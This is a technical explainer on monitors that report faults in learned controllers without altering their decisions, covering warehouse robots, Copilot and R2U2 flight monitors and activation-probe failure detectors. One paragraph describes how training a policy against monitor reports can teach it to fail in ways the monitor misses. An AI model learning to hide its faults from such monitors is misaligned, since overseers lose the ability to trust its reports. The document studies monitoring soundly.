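# Reporting a learned controller's faults without changing its decisions: monitors, interlocks and emergency stops

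## What it means to report a fault without changing a decision

A learned controller chooses its actions using a trained model rather than handwritten rules. Learned controllers drive cars and move warehouse robots, for example, and engineers often attach a monitor, a component that checks the controller's condition while it runs. In some designs the machine stops when the monitor detects a fault, while in others the monitor only records the fault in a message or log entry and the controller acts exactly as it would have without the monitor. With the second design, test results for the controller still apply to the machine in the field with the monitor attached, and an investigator can later look up which faults the system detected. Keeping the report separate from the decision takes some care in any design, and it is a different kind of problem when the monitored component is the classifier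 that decides whether to brake.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins along aisles where people also walk. A trained policy, a model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, picks a speed and a steering angle ten times a second. A stop relay sits between the battery and the motors, and the robot halts when the relay opens.

Several things can open the relay. The gate in the fence around the work area has a switch, and no robot moves while the gate is open. This is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents or stops an action while a stated condition does not hold. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the interlock standard of the International Organization for Standardization, such a gate keeps hazardous functions from starting until it closes and triggers a stop command if someone opens it while they run. The red button on the robot's side is an emergency stop, a control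 that halts a hazardous process and overrides all other commands. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for these buttons, a single human action sets it off and it must work at all times. The robot also has a person detector, a second trained model that reads the camera images and opens the relay when it finds somebody ahead. This detector is a protective classifier, a classifier whose output decides whether a protective action such as braking happens.

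The monitor runs on its own small computer, where it only reads copies of the policy's inputs and outputs and writes lines such as "position estimate drifting" to a log. Each line is a fault report, meaning a message or record of a fault or uncertainty that a system has detected in itself. Here, the system is the robot and monitor together. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, also describes the instrumentation, which connects the monitored system to the monitor and determines which events reach the monitor and whether the two run in step. The monitor's verdict normally goes to a user or to supervising software, which may or may not act on it.

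What counts as a fault is less obvious in a trained model than in a motor. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) follows an older definition by Laprie, in which a fault is the judged or supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure, meaning that the system no longer performs its intended function. In a trained model, the cause may be that the designers chose a family of functions that doesn't contain the right one, that the training data are a poor sample of the world, or that the search for good parameters settled on second-best ones. A person detector trained on very few images of crouching people has a sampling fault, even if all its hardware works.

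### Strict and conditional non-interference

Non-interference means that a system takes the same actions at the same times with or without the monitor attached. Given a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, the controller issues actions a₁, a₂, … at times t₁, t₂, …. The monitor does not interfere if, for every possible input sequence, attaching it leaves each pair (aₖ, tₖ) unchanged. Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, and for those the monitor must leave the probability of each action at each moment unchanged.

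Decisions with and without the monitor have to be compared on the same inputs, because a robot's actions change what its cameras see next. Two real afternoons in the warehouse would never match frame by frame, with or without a monitor. The decisions also have to match for every input. Replaying recorded inputs can catch a monitor interfering, but it can't show that the monitor never will. Only the way the monitor is attached can guarantee that.

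*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), a theoretical paper on monitors for systems with clocks, defines how a monitor is attached to a system so that the monitor cannot change what the system does. The monitor takes a matching step whenever the system acts, and waits for as long as the system waits. If the monitor has no matching step for an action, the system takes the action anyway and the monitor moves to a final state. Some flight-software monitors must meet a similarly strict written requirement.

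Many safety devices can't meet the strict definition and don't need to, because they are designed to stop the system. A weaker version for these devices, conditional non-interference, lets the monitor act only once the system has broken a stated rule or is about to. Until then, the strict version applies. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the two usual requirements for a monitor that enforces a rule. Soundness means that everything the monitored program does obeys the rule. Transparency means that a program that already obeyed the rule produces an equivalent output with the monitor in place.

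Whether a monitor leaves a decision unchanged depends on what "equivalent" means. The most studied design holds back the program's output until the monitor has confirmed that the run is valid so far, then releases it unchanged. The delay is probably harmless for a program that writes files, but a brake command that arrives half a second late is a different action, even if the command itself is intact.

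Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, use a toy server to show why transparency is still too weak. The server takes a request, sends one answer and logs the exchange. The rule forbids a second answer to the same request. Their crudest monitor blocks every output and nearly every input. It is sound, because the server can no longer break the rule, but useless, because it also blocks a server that was behaving well. A second monitor passes the transparency test because it leaves well-behaved servers alone and steps in only when a surplus answer appears. But after deleting that answer, it suppresses everything else, including the log entry that the server was entitled to write.

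Aceto and colleagues therefore add a further requirement, eventual transparency. Whenever the system reaches a state from which it satisfies the rest of the rule, the monitored system must behave like the unmonitored one from then on. Their third monitor deletes the surplus answer and lets the log entry through. In the warehouse, a device that stops a speeding robot and leaves it stopped in the aisle for the rest of the shift would be transparent but not eventually transparent. Their model compares what the system does and in what order, but not when, so a monitor could meet both requirements and still make the robot late.

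For learned controllers, the usual enforcing device is a shield, which checks each action the policy proposes and overrides some of them. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the common standard for shields as intervening if and only if the system would otherwise surely violate its specification. The proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) makes this condition more exact. The shield works from a simplified model of the world and removes an action if, in that model, the environment could still force a violation afterwards. Its interference is minimal relative to that model, but details the model leaves out can cause unnecessary overrides. For example, if the model lets any pedestrian step out at any moment, the shield will block actions that would have been fine in the actual aisle.

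Some rules don't fit the conditional definition. No finite stretch of driving can break the rule "The robot must get back to its charger eventually", because the robot could always go later, so the condition for the shield to act is never met. Anand and colleagues handle such rules with an enforcement parameter that sets how strongly the shield shifts the policy's action probabilities towards the goal. At a low setting, the policy keeps nearly all of the reward it would have received without the shield. A high setting makes sense when the battery is nearly flat. They tested this on a simulated grid robot. The method seems sensible, but it influences the policy before anything has gone wrong, so whoever uses it should count it as interference.

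### Four routes from report to behaviour

Even if the monitor has no authority over the relay, its reports can change what the robot does. Producing them can take computing time from the controller, an automatic switch or a person can act on them, and they can be used in training.

Of the ways a monitor can affect a controller, engineers write most about its use of computing time. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes the probe effect, in which observing a system disturbs it, often by changing its timing. Hardware probes inherently avoid this, while software probes usually intrude a little, and the delays they add can disrupt programs whose parts depend on each other's timing. How much they intrude depends on how the monitor is attached. In synchronous monitoring, as *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for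 Actor-based systems* (2015) describes it, the system pauses after each event until the monitor acknowledges it. This guarantees prompt detection and leaves room for a remedy. Asynchronous monitoring lets the system keep running, with less overhead, but the monitor may detect a violation late, as Bartocci and colleagues point out. Synchronous monitoring is therefore better for intervention but worse for non-interference, so a design team has to know early which of the two it wants.

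Monitors that only report faults can add very little overhead. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) compared a simulated inspection rover with and without monitors, over missions with more and fewer waypoints, and found almost no added overhead. The monitors ran outside the rover's own software and did not attempt enforcement. This evidence is limited because the test was a simulation on an ordinary laptop processor, and a tiny overhead across a whole mission can hide one late brake command. A fixed control cycle can keep small delays from affecting when commands are sent. If commands leave the computer every 100 milliseconds, a policy that finishes computing at 42 milliseconds instead of 40 sends the same command at the same time.

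A fault report most directly becomes a decision when someone wires the monitor's output to a relay, so that the system switches automatically. The word "monitoring" can obscure this. ISO's interlock standard defines "automatic monitoring" as a diagnostic function that initiates a fault reaction, so a machine-safety engineer who asks for monitoring may be asking for exactly what a software engineer means to rule out. Runtime assurance deliberately uses an automatic switch, guarding an unverified controller during operation with a monitor that can hand control to a trusted backup.

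A report can also affect the robot through the person who reads it. If a shift supervisor sees "position estimate drifting" and presses the red button, the robot stops. Strict non-interference still holds, because the controller would act the same for any given inputs. There is nothing wrong with this kind of intervention, and it is usually why anyone wanted the report, but it makes the wording and number of alarms part of the safety design. European machinery law (published on EUR-Lex) requires that the information an operator needs to control a machine be unambiguous and not so extensive that it overloads the operator.

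Reports can also change a controller's decisions more slowly, through training. Engineers may collect a few months of reports and use them as a penalty when they train the next version of the policy. The monitor then has no effect on the robot's behavior during any single shift, but its reports change how the next version behaves. Worse, the penalty rewards the new policy for producing fewer reports, which it can do either by failing less often or by failing in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The log looks the same in both cases. Developers face this problem directly when they train language models to report their own misconduct. Training a monitor on a policy's behavior, by contrast, doesn't change the policy. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained a failure detector this way, using recorded successes and failures of robot policies.

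One common precaution is shadow mode, in which engineers run a detector on live data and record its output without connecting it to any action. The detector then can't trigger a switch, or prompt a person to intervene as long as nobody watches the recording live. It can still affect the controller if the two share a processor, and the training team may later use the recordings to change the controller.

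### Misses, false alarms and rare failures

A monitor can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm when there is no fault. If the monitor checks a written rule, such as "never above walking pace near the packing tables", against a record of events, either mistake points to a bug or a bad sensor that someone can fix. A learned detector makes both kinds of mistake at some rate even when it works as its builders intended, and those rates mislead people when failures are rare.

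Say that one robot run in 1,000 fails. The detector catches 90% of the failing runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which sounds like a decent detector. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which it catches 90 and misses 10. There are also 99,900 good runs, of which it flags 999. That makes 1,089 alarms, and 90 of them are true, or about 8%. In general, with failure rate p, catch rate d and false-flag rate f, the share of true alarms is

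p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Improving the catch rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100 failures, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise that share to roughly 47%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on where the alarms go. In a log, 999 spurious lines do little harm, because an analyst can sort through them later. If the alarms go to the supervisor's screen, eleven out of twelve walks are for nothing, and after a fortnight the supervisor may well stop walking. If the detector is wired to the relay, it causes 999 needless stops along with 90 useful ones, and a robot that halts without warning in a busy aisle is itself a hazard. A large part of the case for reports that change nothing is that a detector's alarms can be worth recording even when they are far too noisy to act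 on.

The 10 misses appear in none of these places. A monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's dangerous situations that the monitor catches, which here is 90% if the failing runs are the dangerous ones. The log alone isn't enough to calculate coverage, so someone has to find the missed failures by other means and count them.

### When the faulty part is the classifier that brakes

So far the monitor has checked the policy, and the two have been separate components with separate outputs. Suppose it now checks the person detector. A picker crouches in the aisle to reach a low shelf, and the detector, which was trained on few examples of crouching people, outputs "clear", so the relay stays closed and the robot keeps driving. The log accurately records the detector's output as "clear", even though there is a person in the aisle.

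When the detector misses a person, it reports "clear", just as it does for an empty aisle. If braking depends on this verdict alone, the reader learns from a report of the verdict only whether the robot braked, which anyone could have seen by watching it. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. When the detector finds a person in an empty aisle, the robot brakes for no reason and people complain.

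A monitor's report is useful only if it contains information that the verdict left out. Otherwise, a report of "clear" is uninformative, even if the monitor runs on its own hardware, takes no computing time from the controller and doesn't interfere with it.

One candidate for what to report is the detector's confidence. The detector probably computed a score before producing its output. With a braking threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.46 and 0.02 both produce "clear", and reporting the score would distinguish them. But the score helps least in the cases where it is most needed, because a model trained on very few examples of crouching people may also give the picker a score of 0.02.

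Instability over time can also indicate a fault. If the output flickers between "person", "box" and "clear" within a second, something is wrong, regardless of the latest output. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar monitoring scheme for robots that handle objects. One monitor checks whether the policy's behaviour is inconsistent from moment to moment, and another checks whether the task has stopped progressing. Neither needs to be trained on examples of failure. Together they allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than either did alone.

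The remaining candidate is disagreement with a second source, such as a laser scanner or a separate model with different training. *RoboMonitor* (2026) divides recent work on robot failure detection into checks by a separate vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) and signals from the control policy itself. Its own monitor is a separate model that learns first from unlabelled robot recordings and then from a smaller labelled set. It estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether the task has failed and whether it is complete. Liu and colleagues' monitor judges the current scene, but also forecasts where the proposed action would lead and estimates the risk there. None of this work concerns a detector wired to a brake, so it shows what kinds of signal are available but not how well they would work in the crouching-picker case. A second source is also useful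 only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's, since two models behind the same smeared lens can agree with each other and both be wrong.

A good extra signal could also be used to brake the robot. If a score of 0.46 is alarming, the designer can lower the threshold to 0.4, and if the laser scanner disagrees, the designer can let it open the relay as well. This is often the right thing to do, though it causes more needless stops. But the combination is then the new protective classifier, with misses of its own that are silent for the same reason as before. The report is left with evidence that is too weak or too noisy to justify stopping the robot but may still be strong enough that somebody should hear about it.

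## Flight-software monitors that may watch but not interfere

Non-interference is a written engineering requirement for monitors in Copilot, a small programming language that the software company Galois and its research partners developed with NASA funding. *Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) introduced the language for monitoring programs that must deliver every output by a fixed deadline, such as those that control aircraft. Engineers test these programs heavily and regulators certify many of them, so a monitor that alters one puts that testing and certification in doubt.

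*Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) describes how an unreported fault led to an incident on a Boeing 777. An accelerometer failed, and the aircraft's fault-tolerance computer switched to a backup. The software had no function for reporting the failure, so nobody did the maintenance. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first accelerometer. As a result, the autopilot made drastic changes to the aircraft's pitch and airspeed shortly after take-off from Perth in August 2005.

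### The FaCTS constraints

Pike, Niller and Wegmann (2011), in *Runtime Verification for Ultra-Critical Systems*, abbreviated Copilot's requirements as FaCTS, for functionality, certifiability, timing and SWaP (size, weight and power).

The functionality requirement is that the monitor must not change what the program does unless the program has already violated its specification. This non-interference is conditional, so a monitor may step in after a violation. Pike and colleagues say little about this requirement because they regard it as common to all runtime monitoring.

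The certifiability constraint requires that adding a monitor not make the program onerous to re-certify. This counts against the classic technique of inserting checking code throughout the program's source. Copilot leaves the source code unchanged, although the 2010 paper claims only that this may make re-certification easier, not unnecessary.

The timing constraint forbids the monitor from disturbing the program's schedule. The monitor may use processor time if engineers know the most it can need, because they can then reserve that much. A monitor with an unpredictable running time is unacceptable, even if it is fast on average.

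Size, weight and power (SWaP) constraints limit what the monitor may add to the machine. The processors may have only a few kilobytes of memory, and a second processor adds weight and draws power. These limits make the timing constraint harder to meet, because the most obvious way to keep a monitor from taking the program's processor time is to run it on a separate processor.

### One rule over five samples

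To write a Copilot monitor, an engineer describes a rule in terms of streams, which are sequences with one value for each tick of a clock. The compiler turns the rule into a C program that repeatedly copies the current values of the variables it watches, updates its own streams, and, if the rule is broken, makes a call, known as the trigger, to a function outside the monitor.

The C program keeps only as many past readings as the rule needs, in a fixed-length array where each new reading overwrites the oldest. It allocates no more memory while running, and it executes the same number of statements each cycle whatever the readings are. Pike and colleagues note in the 2011 paper that hardware effects such as cache misses can still make cycles differ slightly in duration, but that a constant number of statements makes the timing easier to analyse.

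The 2012 paper gives a rule for an engine controller: if the temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds, the fuel injector should not be running. The monitor takes a sample every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the injector stays on and the temperature probe gives these readings:

| Cycle | Time | Temperature | Rise that the monitor checks | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 90.0 | none yet | no |
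| 2 | 0.1 s | 90.8 | none yet | no |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 91.9 | none yet | no |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 93.5 | 91.9 − 90.0 = 1.9 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 94.0 | 93.5 − 90.8 = 2.7 | yes |

During the first three cycles the monitor has too little history, so it fills the gaps with 500 degrees, the engine's maximum temperature, which keeps the trigger from firing. From the fourth cycle, it compares the previous reading with the one 0.2 seconds before that. The temperature had already risen too fast at 0.3 seconds, but the trigger fires at 0.4. However, the monitor uses the injector's current state, so the trigger would not have fired if the controller had cut the fuel in that last tenth of a second.

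A Copilot monitor can affect things outside itself only through a trigger, which calls a function that the engineer writes. That function could add a line to a log or shut down the engine. In the 2011 paper's example, the trigger is named "shutoff". Whether a Copilot monitor only reports faults therefore depends on the engineer's function, which is not part of the monitor.

### What sampling misses

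If the temperature spikes and falls back between two readings, the monitor misses it. Rules about sequences are even harder to check, because sampling can then cause false alarms as well as misses. Pike and colleagues give the example of a variable that should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. If the program correctly produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor skips the second 0, it records 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the program wrongly produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor reads the second value twice, it records 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and misses the fault.

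Researchers had mostly avoided sampling for this reason. Pike and colleagues argue that it suits flight software, which already runs on fixed schedules. They say that if the program and the monitor share a clock and both follow fixed schedules, the monitor can still miss a fault but cannot raise a false alarm. For example, a program that has slipped off its schedule may happen to hold the right values whenever the monitor samples them. The papers call a miss a "false positive" because the monitor wrongly accepts the sequence.

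The claim about false alarms depends partly on how a fault is defined. Pike and colleagues also count a broken monitor, or a loss of synchronisation between the monitor and the software it watches, as a fault worth reporting. That seems more reasonable for a maintenance log than for a trigger that shuts down an engine.

Sampling doesn't completely remove the timing problem either. The monitor can run in time slots that the program leaves free, or on a separate processor, which needs extra synchronisation. In their experiments, Pike and colleagues used hardware interrupts to start the monitor at fixed intervals, and warn that it must finish quickly or the program may miss other interrupts. The rules also measure time in ticks rather than seconds. Doubling the engine monitor's sampling rate without changing the rule would make it check for a 2.3-degree rise within 0.1 seconds, so it would miss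 slower rises that it should catch.

### Flights with blocked airspeed tubes

Pike and colleagues tested Copilot on a small-scale Edge 540 aircraft with five pitot tubes, which measure air pressure to determine airspeed. Faulty pitot systems have contributed to several airline accidents. Four small processors each read their own tube and a shared fifth tube 16 times a second. The Copilot monitors on these processors exchanged readings, relayed what they had received, took majority votes, and averaged the results after discarding the extreme values. One processor saved the readings and votes to a memory card for later analysis.

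In each of five flights, the team made one monitor send random values to the others, different for each recipient. They also blocked some of the tubes by hand, one with a cap and others with adhesive tape, and flew two control flights with every tube clear. With one tube capped and another taped, the three healthy processors still calculated closely matching pressures. With three of the five tubes blocked, the processors also agreed with each other, but on a wrong value.

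The tests were realistic in that the aircraft flew and the team physically blocked the tubes, but there were only a handful of flights, and the paper gives no miss or false-alarm rates. The failure is probably the most useful result for fault reporting, because a monitor that checked only whether the processors agreed would have reported nothing wrong.

In a second study, which injected no faults, the team wrote a monitor to search radio messages between small aircraft and ground stations for "ghost packets", stretches of data that look like a valid message but were never sent as one. If the radio link drops and returns at the wrong moment, a receiver could mistake one for a real command. The monitor read stored logs, so it could not have interfered with anything. It found 32 ghost packets in about 660 megabytes of logs from several months of testing.

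### R2U2 and the meaning of "unobtrusive"

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), another monitor for flight systems, began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, describe software versions and a version that runs on a separate FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The chip takes no processing time from the flight computer. It reads sensor and software values from the aircraft's message bus, the channel its components share, so engineers don't have to add checking code to the flight software.

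Rozier and Schumann's definition of unobtrusive, which closely resembles FaCTS, requires a monitor to respect the system's functionality, certifiability, timing and physical tolerances. How much the monitor may do under this definition depends on the aircraft. On NASA's Swift, an uncrewed aircraft that already had flight certification, R2U2 could only read from the bus. On another NASA platform, the Autonomy Operating System, it can also publish messages about the system's health, and Rozier and Schumann still count it as unobtrusive. Other onboard applications may act on those messages, so a monitor can be unobtrusive in this sense and still change what the aircraft does.

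R2U2 is more explicit than Copilot about verdicts that aren't ready yet. If a rule requires a value to stay true for two ticks in a row, a true value at the first tick isn't enough to determine whether the rule holds. For each such rule, R2U2 runs one check that outputs a verdict as soon as there is enough information and another that outputs true, false or maybe at every tick. The regular output also shows that the monitor is still working, which an engineer can't tell from an empty fault log.

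Rozier and Schumann describe a test on recorded data from the Swift. A configuration error had corrupted data from its magnetometer, which senses the Earth's magnetic field, and the aircraft was grounded for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. When the researchers replayed the recording, R2U2 diagnosed the problem in real time. Its rules checked, for example, that about 64 data packets arrived each second and that the magnetometer registered movement when the aircraft turned. A probabilistic model then estimated which of five possible faults best explained the broken rules. The test demonstrated diagnosis well, but the same failure had motivated the rules, so the test provides little evidence about faults that the engineers hadn't seen before.

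### A neural network on the runway

NASA researchers have also used R2U2 alongside a neural network that helps an uncrewed aircraft taxi. The network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller steers using these estimates. All the experiments took place in a flight simulator.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list the signals that R2U2 reads, once per second, and the rules that it checks. The main ones are:

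| Signal | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance and heading | The network | The estimates must not jump around or stay frozen for long |
| Estimated distance and heading | The network | Near one edge of the runway, the aircraft must not keep pointing towards that edge |
| Position at the start | Navigation system | The network's first estimate must be close to it |
| Speed | Front wheel and navigation system | The aircraft must keep moving down the runway |
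| Brightness, blur and blocked areas | Camera image | The image must stay usable |
| Local time | Aircraft | The system may run only between 9:00 and 14:30 |

Most rules allow short lapses, because the steering controller can handle a brief bad estimate and the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms. In the example from He and Schumann, the rule about the runway's edge allows lapses of up to ten seconds.

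He, Schumann and Yu chose many of the limits in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* by running the simulator with different starting positions, headings and conditions. They found that almost every run would have violated a limit of 30 feet from the centre line, about half would have violated a limit of 40 feet, and none would have violated a limit of 50. The right limit depends on how wide the runway is and how much risk the operator accepts, which simulation can't determine.

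The rule about the time of day also came from these simulations. The network was trained on images taken at 9 in the morning, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway and caused errors. R2U2 can't detect these errors directly, so the rule checks the time instead.

The network's estimates go to the steering controller through a switch, while the R2U2 monitor receives copies and sends its verdict to the switch as a separate signal. *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) explains that the switch normally passes the estimates on. If the aircraft breaks an important rule, the switch can replace the network with a simpler backup or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. Someone who wanted only fault reports could disconnect R2U2 from the switch and keep everything else.

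The 2024 design separates the monitor from the controller less cleanly. It has two networks, and some of the monitor's rules choose whichever performs better in the current conditions. One network should do most of the steering when the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line, and the other when it is to the left. Neither position is a fault, so the monitor now takes part in ordinary steering decisions, which even conditional non-interference does not allow. Testing either network alone is therefore no longer enough to predict how the aircraft will behave.

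Having two networks makes sense, though. When He and Schumann simulated dirt in different places on the camera lens, the first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain areas, while the second was less sensitive to dirt. The design therefore switches to the second network when R2U2 detects dirt in one of those areas. He and Schumann don't give miss or false-alarm rates for the monitor, so it isn't clear how often the design would switch at the right time.

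After the start of the run, none of the listed rules compares the network's position estimate with an independent one. The rule about the runway's edge relies on the network's estimate, so it does not trigger if the aircraft drifts to the right while the network keeps placing it near the centre line.

### Checking the monitor itself

A faulty monitor could miss problems, raise false alarms or damage the program it watches. Rozier and Schumann suggest running hardware and software copies of R2U2 together, because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. The Copilot team first tested its compiler on millions of randomly generated monitors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) later introduced CopilotVerifier, which produces a mathematical proof for each monitor the compiler translates.

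The proof compares the engineer's specification with the C program. It first shows that both start with the same stored values. It then shows that if their stored values match before a cycle, and both receive the same new readings, the values also match after the cycle. They therefore match after any number of cycles. The proof also shows that both call the same triggers at the same ticks with the same data. For a thermostat that averages its last five readings, the single-cycle part of the proof consists of 44 small claims, 30 of which check that the program stays within the bounds of its array.

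Those 30 claims matter for non-interference as well as correctness, because engineers link the monitor's code into an existing control system, where a stray write could corrupt the controller's data. While developing CopilotVerifier, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory and incorrect C code. Copilot's developers have since fixed them.

The proof relies on the Clang compiler, with its optimisations turned down, and on the other tools that model the C program. It shows that both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, but doesn't examine the arithmetic itself. It assumes that the trigger functions don't change the monitor's memory, which their writers have to ensure. Under one setting, a monitor that can crash still passes if the specification fails on the same inputs. The proof doesn't cover how long a cycle takes, so engineers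 have to establish the timing part of FaCTS separately.

A larger limit is that the specification may be wrong. Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that the C program matches the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification enforces what the engineers intended. CopilotVerifier does only the first. The Copilot papers themselves show how easily a specification can differ from what was intended. In the 2011 paper, a rule about engine probes that have exceeded 250 degrees appears in code that tests for readings below 250. The 2010 version of the engine rule traced above uses zeros as placeholders instead of 500. As printed, it would compare the first reading of 90 degrees with zero and report a dangerous rise on the second cycle. These are probably slips in illustrations and not in flight code, but proving that the C program matches the specification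 would not catch either of them.

With a neural network, the engineers may not be able to write the rule they need. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that networks typically learn from labelled data without formal requirements. According to *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*, this rules out formal reasoning about their behaviour. For the runway network, the obvious rule is that its estimate should match the aircraft's true position, but R2U2 has no signal for that position. The engineers instead wrote rules about symptoms and conditions, and they could add the one about afternoons only after the problem had appeared in the simulator. If the network has a similar weakness that nobody has found, it could give smooth, plausible but wrong estimates on a clear morning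 without breaking any of the rules.

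## Detectors that read a network's hidden activations

When engineers can't write a rule to detect a neural network's mistakes, they can try to learn one from examples. They run the network many times, label each run a success or a failure, and train a small detector to tell the two apart. The detector can read the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. These may contain signs of a failure before it appears in the network's output.

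### Copying a layer without disturbing it

The simplest such detector is a linear probe. It takes the activations of one layer, a list of numbers h, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function converts it to p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for failures and close to 0 for successes. Suppose a layer has three activations, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and training gives w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, adding b gives 0.2, and p is about 0.55.

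Real layers have thousands of activations, so it is easy to overrate a probe. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how language models handle politically sensitive prompts, trained probes on only 48 prompts, with 4,096 activations per prompt in one of the models. With that many weights and so few examples, some choice of w will separate almost any labelling, so a perfect score on the training examples means little. The study also trained control probes on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If the controls score just as well, the original probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to politics. A failure detector needs a similar check, preferably on runs that were not used to train it.

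The probe doesn't change the network's output because the network never uses anything the probe computes. Let f be the layers up to the hidden activations h, and let g be the remaining layers. For an input x, the network computes h = f(x) and then the action a = g(h), while the probe computes p from a copy of h. Neither f nor g depends on p or on the probe's parameters w and b, so the action for any x is the same with or without the probe. This holds only if the probe's code never writes to the original h and the engineers keep the network's own weights fixed while they train the probe. A probe on the same processor can still delay the action slightly.

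A probe can also use only the information in the layer it reads. If the network produces the same activations h for an empty aisle and an aisle with a crouching person, the probe must give both the same p.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

Much of the recent work on reading activations in robots concerns vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often fail at unfamiliar tasks, and *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training but 30–60% on new ones. The paper introduces a detector, also called SAFE, that is meant to work on both kinds of task.

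SAFE reads the activations in the policy's final layer, just before the policy turns them into movements. One version passes the activations through a small two-layer network at each step and adds up the results, so its failure score can only rise during a run. The other uses an LSTM, a small network with a memory of earlier steps. The developers labelled each training run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

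SAFE was tested on three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in two simulators. π0-FAST was also run on a real Franka Emika Panda arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. The data for each real task included 30 successful and 30 failed runs. In each round of testing, three of the 13 tasks were chosen at random and kept out of training.

The results below use ROC-AUC, which is the chance, in percent, that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50. Some baselines don't work with every policy, so their simulation averages cover fewer tests.

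| Detector | What it reads | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, two-layer version | Final-layer activations | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | Final-layer activations | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures (Euclidean) | Final-layer activations | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Learned novelty detector (LogpZO) | Final-layer activations | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
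| Disagreement between successive movement plans (STAC-Single) | Actions | 73.7 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| Highest uncertainty in any output token | Output probabilities | 58.0 | 59.2 | 53.5 |

SAFE did best, but its score of 64 on new tasks with a real arm is not much better than guessing. On those tasks, its lead over the distance method is smaller than the standard deviation between rounds of testing, which was about 6 points. The developers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the network's activations during failures had less in common.

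The developers also had to remove run length as a clue to the outcome. In one simulator, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would have separated the two perfectly. They therefore compared scores for all runs of a task at the same elapsed time, the length of the shortest run.

Some competing methods sample ten possible actions from the policy at each step and measure how much they differ. In simulation, these methods beat SAFE on new tasks for two of the policies. But generating ten actions instead of one takes π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST about 2.2 times as long, and this delay could change when the robot acts. SAFE adds less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time either policy needs to compute an action.

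People watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have intervened, to measure how early SAFE raises the alarm. In simulation, SAFE could flag failures before that point. For π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, with the alarm set to tolerate false alarms in 15% of successful runs. The arm is unlikely to have made a mistake by then, so the detector was probably recognising difficult starting scenes. That would help someone decide whether to start the task, but would be little help in working out what is going wrong.

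Reading activations may not be necessary. *ActProbe* (2026) concludes that the actions alone are enough to detect failures, using how consistent the planned movements are over time and how large they are. Such a monitor needs only a copy of the policy's output. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses both activations and actions. It measures how far the final layer's activations lie from those seen during fine-tuning, and checks whether overlapping movement plans agree. It needs no failed runs for training, which is useful if failures are hard to collect.

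Activations have a clearer advantage when the report has to explain the fault. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) read a layer near the middle of the policy and pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. A fixed rule matches features to names from a list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and a name counts as confirmed only if it still fits on runs not used to choose it.

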